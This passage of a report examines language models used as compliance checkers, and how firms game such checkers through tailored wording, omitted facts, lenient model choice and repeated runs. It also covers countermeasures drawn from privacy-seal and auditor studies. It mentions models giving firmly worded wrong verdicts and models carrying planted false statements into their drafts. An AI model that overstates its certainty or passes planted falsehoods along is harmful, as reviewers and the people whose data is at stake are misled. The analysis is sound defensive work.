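Language also made a difference. GPT-4o worded 42% of its English answers firmly, and 11% of those were wrong. In Mandarin, it worded 80% firmly, and 18% of those were wrong. So about 5% of all its English answers were both firm and wrong, compared with about 14% of the Mandarin ones. In German, 53% of the answers sounded firm. A European company that runs one checker in several languages could therefore get verdicts that sound more certain in one office than in another, even when the contracts are similar.

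Rathi and colleagues then showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with the opening words of a model's answer, in English and in their other language, and had them decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied heavily on firmly worded answers in every language. In Japanese they were also more likely than in English to rely on answers that sounded unsure, perhaps because polite Japanese often uses such phrases. So although models hedge more often in Japanese, their hedges did less to discourage reliance there.

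The participants saw only the first words of an answer, so the experiment measures how much they trusted its tone. A lawyer reviewing a verdict has the contract and can read the clause, but one who must approve 60 verdicts in a morning has little time to do so and is closer to the participants' situation. Rathi and colleagues also mention earlier findings that people rely even more on plain answers, which express no degree of certainty, than on emphatic ones. A bare "compliant" in a spreadsheet is a plain answer. The paper also cites research that found explanations can increase reliance, so a fluent justification attached to each verdict may make reviewers less careful.

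Tests with compliance professionals are rarer. The practitioners in *Privy* worked with a model's suggestions, not its verdicts. Aithos's experts reviewed a model's verdicts, but the test did not measure how many wrong verdicts they accepted.

Review works better when reviewers write down their own answers before seeing the checker's, because the company then gets two independent opinions and a list of disagreements to discuss. This takes more time, so it suits the open standards and the high-risk suppliers. The company can also measure d directly by planting wrong verdicts among those under review. If a reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 35% and 65%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the approval step is a weaker safeguard than the procedure manual describes.

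For some decisions, it also matters legally whether the reviewer really decides. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Verdicts on supplier contracts don't fall under this rule because they are not decisions about a person. But if Trolley used a model to decide whether to accept customers' requests to have their data erased, and an employee confirmed each refusal without reading it, the refusals could count as solely automated decisions by the same reasoning.

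### Two documented failures

The best-documented failure comes from a related field, welfare compliance. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to penalise job seekers who miss their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

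The errors came to light because a welfare academic read the report and contacted a journalist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations forwarded the journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asked for a response by the end of the day. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter to the head of the department. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the roughly A$440,000 contract, according to CFO Dive.

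The errors, the apology and the refund are established. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model, but that does not prove which errors came from the model, and Paoli's article calls them "alleged" AI-generated errors. A company that relies on checkers can learn more from how the errors got through than from where they came from. Both the consultants and the client could have looked up the references in minutes, but the report went out anyway. According to the letter's footer, a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability. If this had been an assurance report on data protection, the department would have recovered a fifth of its money and still been answerable to the authority.

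The facts are much less certain in the 2026 dispute over Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. A Substack author writing as DeepDelver accused the company of giving customers fake evidence of compliance. Delve denied this. According to AIChief's summary of its reply, Delve said that it provides templates to help customers document their processes, not pre-filled evidence, and that customers may choose their own auditor or use one from its network.

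By 4 April Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways. According to the Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising TechCrunch's reporting, Delve removed auditing firms it considered substandard from its network and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks that look for security holes). One of its executives conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, but did not admit in that statement to fabricating evidence. The accusation of fabrication is one author's account, not the finding of a court or authority.

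Whichever side is right, Delve's customers had a problem because one company supplied the templates, collected the evidence and recommended the auditor, so a favourable result depended on that company at every step. A model that drafts Trolley's impact assessment and then reviews it puts Trolley in a similar position, even if nobody is dishonest.

### The same mistake in many firms

When many firms rely on the same model, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 shops face a new legal question, such as whether they must name an analytics firm that receives only coded data. If each shop asks its own lawyer, and each lawyer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 shops will get it wrong, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If they all ask one model that has a 10% chance of having learned the wrong rule, there is a 90% chance that no shop gets it wrong and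 a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, but an error in the shared model affects the customers of every shop at once.

Lawyers are not fully independent either, since they read the same commentaries and go to the same conferences. But they talk to lawyers on the other side. Trolley's contract with its newsletter company normally passes two reviewers, one for each party. If each misses a hidden gap 20% of the time, the chance that both miss it depends on the correlation between their errors, written ρ:

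chance that both miss = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

| Correlation between the reviewers' errors | Chance that both miss the gap |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 20% |

If both parties use the same model with similar prompts, the second review adds little. In Demir's test of legal citations, a decision model repeated about half of Gemini's errors, although the two are different kinds of system. Other results show less overlap. Each of the four setups that Aryal and colleagues tested found contradictions that the others missed, and Li and colleagues' three models rarely agreed on which facts were missing. Models' errors are therefore partly correlated, and the strength of the correlation probably varies with the question. Because models learn from much the same text, they are most likely to share an error when a great deal of that text repeats an outdated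 rule, as with the commentary on the overturned 2023 judgment about coded data.

An advantage of shared errors is that somebody can correct them all at once. A vendor that discovers its checker has misread a rule can rerun every contract and warn every customer, if it kept the records and is willing to admit the mistake, whereas nobody but the lawyer can find the contracts affected by a lawyer's misreading. An authority would also notice a shared error quickly, since the first shop it inspected would show it. But the vendor and the authority can find the error only if somebody judges the question without relying on the model. An authority that screened policies with the same model as the shops would pass all 1,000.

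Companies can lower the correlation fairly cheaply by drafting documents with one model and checking them with another, and by having a lawyer read a random sample of the contracts that pass, including ones the checker was sure about. Only the lawyer's review would reveal a mistake common to all the models. Suppliers also have a reason to learn what a widely used checker accepts and to write their contracts accordingly, which the next section discusses.

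## How verdicts can be gamed

In most of the uses described so far, the firm under review picks the checker, writes the documents and supplies the facts. The vendor wants the firm to renew its subscription and the manager wants to launch the product, so neither has much reason to object to a lenient verdict. The customers whose data the firm misuses never see the file. If Trolley gets a pass it does not deserve, nobody who took part in the check loses anything until an authority or a journalist investigates.

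Some checkers rely almost entirely on what the firm says about itself. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) present one that extracts control questions from regulations and answers them from the company's own documentation, even where the company depends on a cloud provider to comply. They tried it in a Big Four accounting firm and compared its results with manual compliance reports. That comparison tests whether the software reads the documents as an auditor would, but not whether the documents are true, unless the auditors also checked other evidence.

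People can game verdicts without bad intent. An employee may rerun a checker after a surprising failure, believing the failure was a glitch, or recommend the tool that colleagues complain about least, believing their complaints about the other tools were fair.

### Writing for the checklist

A checker that works through a list of requirements passes text that matches the list. Kim and colleagues convert regulations into checklists and decision trees so that a reviewer can trace each verdict to a rule. But a firm that has seen the rules, or has run a few drafts through the software, can learn which phrases pass. Trolley would soon find that "for as long as we need them" counts as a storage statement, and would have no reason to mention the two-year limit it actually applies. Generic documents can satisfy a checklist by accident, but a firm that writes for the checker stops improving its text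 once it passes.

The harm from adding text just to pass a check depends on the document. A processor that adds a deletion clause to its contract only to pass a customer's check must still delete the data, because the clause is binding. But a sentence added to a privacy policy or an impact assessment changes nothing unless the firm acts on it.

Kim and colleagues expand each checklist item into questions about possible violations and the evidence in the particular case. A stock phrase should be less likely to satisfy "which records did you delete, and when?" than "is there a deletion clause?", though the firm still supplies the answer.

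### Leaving facts out or misstating them

How a firm can best deceive a checker depends on how the checker treats missing information. If the checker finds a violation only when the record proves one, the firm gains by leaving out the damaging fact. If it treats a missing legal basis as a breach, the firm gains by claiming a legal basis, even a false one. Omission is usually safer for the firm because it can pass for an oversight. A checker can make both tactics harder by answering "cannot tell" and asking for a record that a dishonest firm would have to forge, such as a contract with a location data broker.

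Human reviewers who rely on the firm's account have the same weakness. According to Edelman's study of privacy seals, described below, the American seal company TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 after users complained, and found nothing wrong. A lawsuit by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold 7.2 million users' names, email addresses, street addresses and phone numbers, although its privacy policy promised not to.

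False statements can also enter a document without the drafting firm's knowledge. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) found in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* that models drafting industrial compliance documents often carried planted false statements into their drafts.

### Choosing a lenient checker

A company could get a better score by choosing which model checks its compliance. In the AI Act test by Marino and colleagues, switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 mini could have raised a company's score by an average of nearly one point on the five-point scale. The prompt and the language of the documents also affect the results. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on passages from financial reports. The best prompt differed from model to model, and good performance on reports under international accounting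 standards did not carry over to reports under German law, probably because those reports were in German.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm wants a lenient compliance checker or an accurate one, because either kind of firm will drop a product that raises many flags. A firm that wants accuracy has good reason to drop the product if most of the flags are false, and only a test on documents with known answers would show which kind of firm it is.

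Buyers of human audits already face this problem. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warns company boards about "audit mills" that sell cheap and easy SOC reports, in which an auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls. Delve, the compliance start-up discussed earlier, faces accusations about the same kind of report. Its accusers allege that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, and that draft reports contained conclusions before customers had submitted any evidence (Chio, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, 2026). Chio, who heads a company that vets suppliers, adds that the allegations remain unproven. Delve's founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign" (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). The company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions (IANS Research,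 *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026).

Standard templates would also make reports look alike, so similarity alone proves nothing. It is still a warning sign, and anyone with a few hundred reports can check for it in minutes, though a customer with only one cannot.

### Asking again until it passes

Because most models choose their words partly at random, a firm can also submit the same file again and keep the best result. If a defective file passes a single run with probability p, and the runs are independent, then:

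chance of at least one pass in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 20% and ten runs, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

| Chance of passing one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At the $0.27 that Hassani and colleagues paid to check a contract in 2024, ten runs cost $2.70.

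Repeated attempts also make a pass almost useless to whoever receives it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files are defective, and a checker passes 90% of the sound files and 20% of the defective ones. After one run each, 810 sound and 20 defective files have passed, so 2.4% of the passes are wrong. If every firm may try up to ten times and the runs are independent, practically all 900 sound files pass along with 89 defective ones. Then 9% of the passes are wrong, compared with 10% if there were no checker.

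The runs are not always independent. Ten runs will mostly return the same verdict if the developer sets the randomness to its minimum or if the model has learned an outdated rule. The firm then gains little by repeating the question word for word, but small changes to the wording can still produce a different verdict on a disputed point, as the experiment with GPT-4.1 showed.

The 20% may also be an average over many files. If one defective file in five always passes and the other four never do, the average is still 20%, but the chance of at least one pass in ten tries also stays at 20%, because repeated tries don't help. If pass rates vary between files so that two runs on the same file have a correlation of 0.5 (with the rates following a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions), the chance after ten tries is 46%. A company that wants to know how vulnerable its checker is to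 repeated tries should therefore run each test file several times, because a single run per file gives the average but doesn't show how pass rates vary between files.

Firms can pass more often than the formula predicts if they revise the file between runs, and a checker that explains why a file failed helps them revise. If the chance of passing rises from 20% to 30% and then 40% as the firm edits, its chance of passing at least once in three tries is 66%, against 49% with no edits. Some of that gain is legitimate, since firms are supposed to repair defects that a checker finds. Edits are gaming when they change the wording and leave the defect in place.

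### What happened with a privacy seal

Companies that certify websites provide the best evidence on what happens when a firm picks and pays its own judge. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal they displayed to assure visitors about privacy. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and collected a fee only from those it approved.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the web's most popular. He measured each site's true quality with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each form to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloadable programs on separate virtual computers to look for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

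| | Sites | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to fail. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of address, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. He argues that this was adverse selection, so the seal need not have made any site worse. The sites with the most to hide were the most eager for a seal, and the check did not stop them. A certificate is evidence that a site is good only if good sites get it more often than bad ones, but here 0.17% of the good sites had the seal and 0.38% of the bad ones.

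The Better Business Bureau, a business self-regulation body, ran the BBBOnLine seal and evaluated applicants in more detail. Its sites did slightly better than average, with three failures where about seven would be normal, but chance could explain the gap. Among the sites with forms or downloads, the paper's printed estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, though also not significant. The stricter seal was slow to obtain, and the Bureau had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the seal to new applicants.

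Edelman suggests that visitors are slow to stop trusting a seal that means nothing, or that enough of them never stop, so later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. In TRUSTe's membership lists, the share of bad sites rose from zero among the 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. He applied then-current test results to the old lists, so the trend assumes that each site's quality had not changed.

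TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's numbers, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still send junk mail. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor measured what annoys or endangers visitors, which overlaps only partly with what TRUSTe certified and hardly at all with the GDPR. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he discloses.

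The study is relevant to compliance badges that a software company sells to firms to show their customers, because a firm with something to hide has an extra reason to buy one. It has little relevance to a checker that a company uses privately to sort its contracts, because no customer sees the result.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the privacy certification company TRUSTe of breaking its promise to review every certified company each year. According to the complaint, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. The company agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. The FTC's final order (2015) bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting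 its certification process.

The case concerns a broken promise about procedure and does not establish that any of the certified companies misused data. An automated checker would remove most of the cost of an annual review, which is the main reason to skip one. A company could still leave last year's "compliant" badge on its website after redesigning its app, so a verdict should include its date and which version was checked.

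### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Edelman's comparison cannot separate the effect of the payment model from the effect of who applied. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution authority. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors never took all the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports.

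Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the 233 plants:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks;
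- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half and 35,000 for the worst quarter.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants.

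The false reports clustered just under the pollution limit. For particulate matter (fine dust), auditors under the old rules placed nearly three-quarters of plants there, when only 19% belonged there. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network that ran the trial. An authority that receives scores from compliance checkers could look for similar bunching just above the pass mark. Honest firms that revise a document until it passes would also produce some bunching, so it would justify an inspection but would not prove gaming.

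Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as one package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. Repeat measurements alone would be weak, for example, because auditors known for leniency would still attract business as long as plants chose whom to hire.

The trial is good evidence that changing who chooses, pays and verifies a judge can change the judge's verdicts. It is a weaker guide to data protection, for three reasons. Two engineers with the same instrument should get nearly the same reading, so a false report is easy to prove, whereas two lawyers can honestly disagree about legitimate interests. Gujarat's authority also punished polluters hard when it had evidence, and had cut off the electricity or water of almost 10% of plants at some point in the year before the trial. Finally, the auditors responded to money themselves, whereas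 the fee for a language model's verdicts goes to the vendor that sets its prompt and pass mark.

### Making gaming harder

| Countermeasure | What it hinders | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts from independent sources | Omissions and false statements | Part of the Gujarat package; researchers can also collect such facts from apps and websites |
| Random assignment and central pay | Choosing a lenient checker | Part of the Gujarat package |
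| Logging every run | Repeating until it passes | No known trial |
| Random human audits | All four kinds of gaming | Part of the Gujarat package, as repeat measurements |
| Penalties for false inputs | Omissions and false statements | No known trial on firms; Gujarat's accuracy pay applied to auditors |

No trial appears to have tested any of these measures against firms that try to game a language model, so the case for them rests on the evidence from Gujarat and on arithmetic.

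Independent evidence, such as recorded network traffic, protects best against false statements because the firm does not write it. But someone has to collect it, and if Trolley sold data from its own database, the sale would leave no trace in the app. For official certification, Article 42(6) of the GDPR already requires applicants to give the certification body all the information and access to their processing that are necessary for the procedure.

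Random assignment has worked across Gujarat, where software has matched auditors to plants since March 2015 and neither side can influence the choice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A certification scheme could draw a checker from an approved pool in the same way and pay the vendors from a common fund. Nobody could impose this on a company that uses a checker internally. Random assignment would also achieve little if all the checkers in the pool run on the same model, or if firms can practise on each of them beforehand.

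Logging every run makes it harder for a firm to pass by repeating the check. A defective file that passes 20% of runs has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten, but only a 0.6% chance of passing six or more. A customer who sees all ten results will therefore rarely be fooled by a file that would fool a customer who sees only the best one. The vendor or the customer has to keep the log, since a firm that keeps its own can delete the failures. Even then, the log won't include practice runs on another account or a similar model. Checking the submitted version a fixed number of times, with questions the firm has not seen, would make practice runs less useful. Firms are entitled to know the law in advance, but they have no obvious right to see the exact prompt.

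A lawyer's random sample of the passed files, recommended earlier for finding shared errors, can also find gamed ones. If 10% of a checker's passes are undeserved, a careful lawyer who reads 30 of them has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of meeting at least one. Deterring a firm takes more. Let G be what it gains by cheating, a the chance of an audit and d the chance that the audit detects the problem. Cheating stops paying when the penalty F satisfies:

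F > G / (a × d)

Suppose Trolley earns €100,000 from selling location data, and a lawyer with access to its servers would notice 95% of the time. If auditors visit 20% of firms, the same rate at which the engineers in Gujarat repeated readings, the penalty must exceed about €526,000 to deter the sale. If they visit 2%, it must exceed about €5.3 million, but a smaller fine would already bankrupt many small companies. Frequent audits with moderate penalties are therefore more practical than rare audits with very large ones.

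Penalties for false inputs work only if somebody can prove that the input was false and that the firm knew it. A signed statement with each submission ("we share location data with nobody") makes both easier to prove, because it names a person and leaves less room to call an omission an oversight. Edelman also proposed making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes when they fail to take reasonable care. Such liability would give a vendor of compliance checkers a reason to refuse the customers who most want an easy pass.
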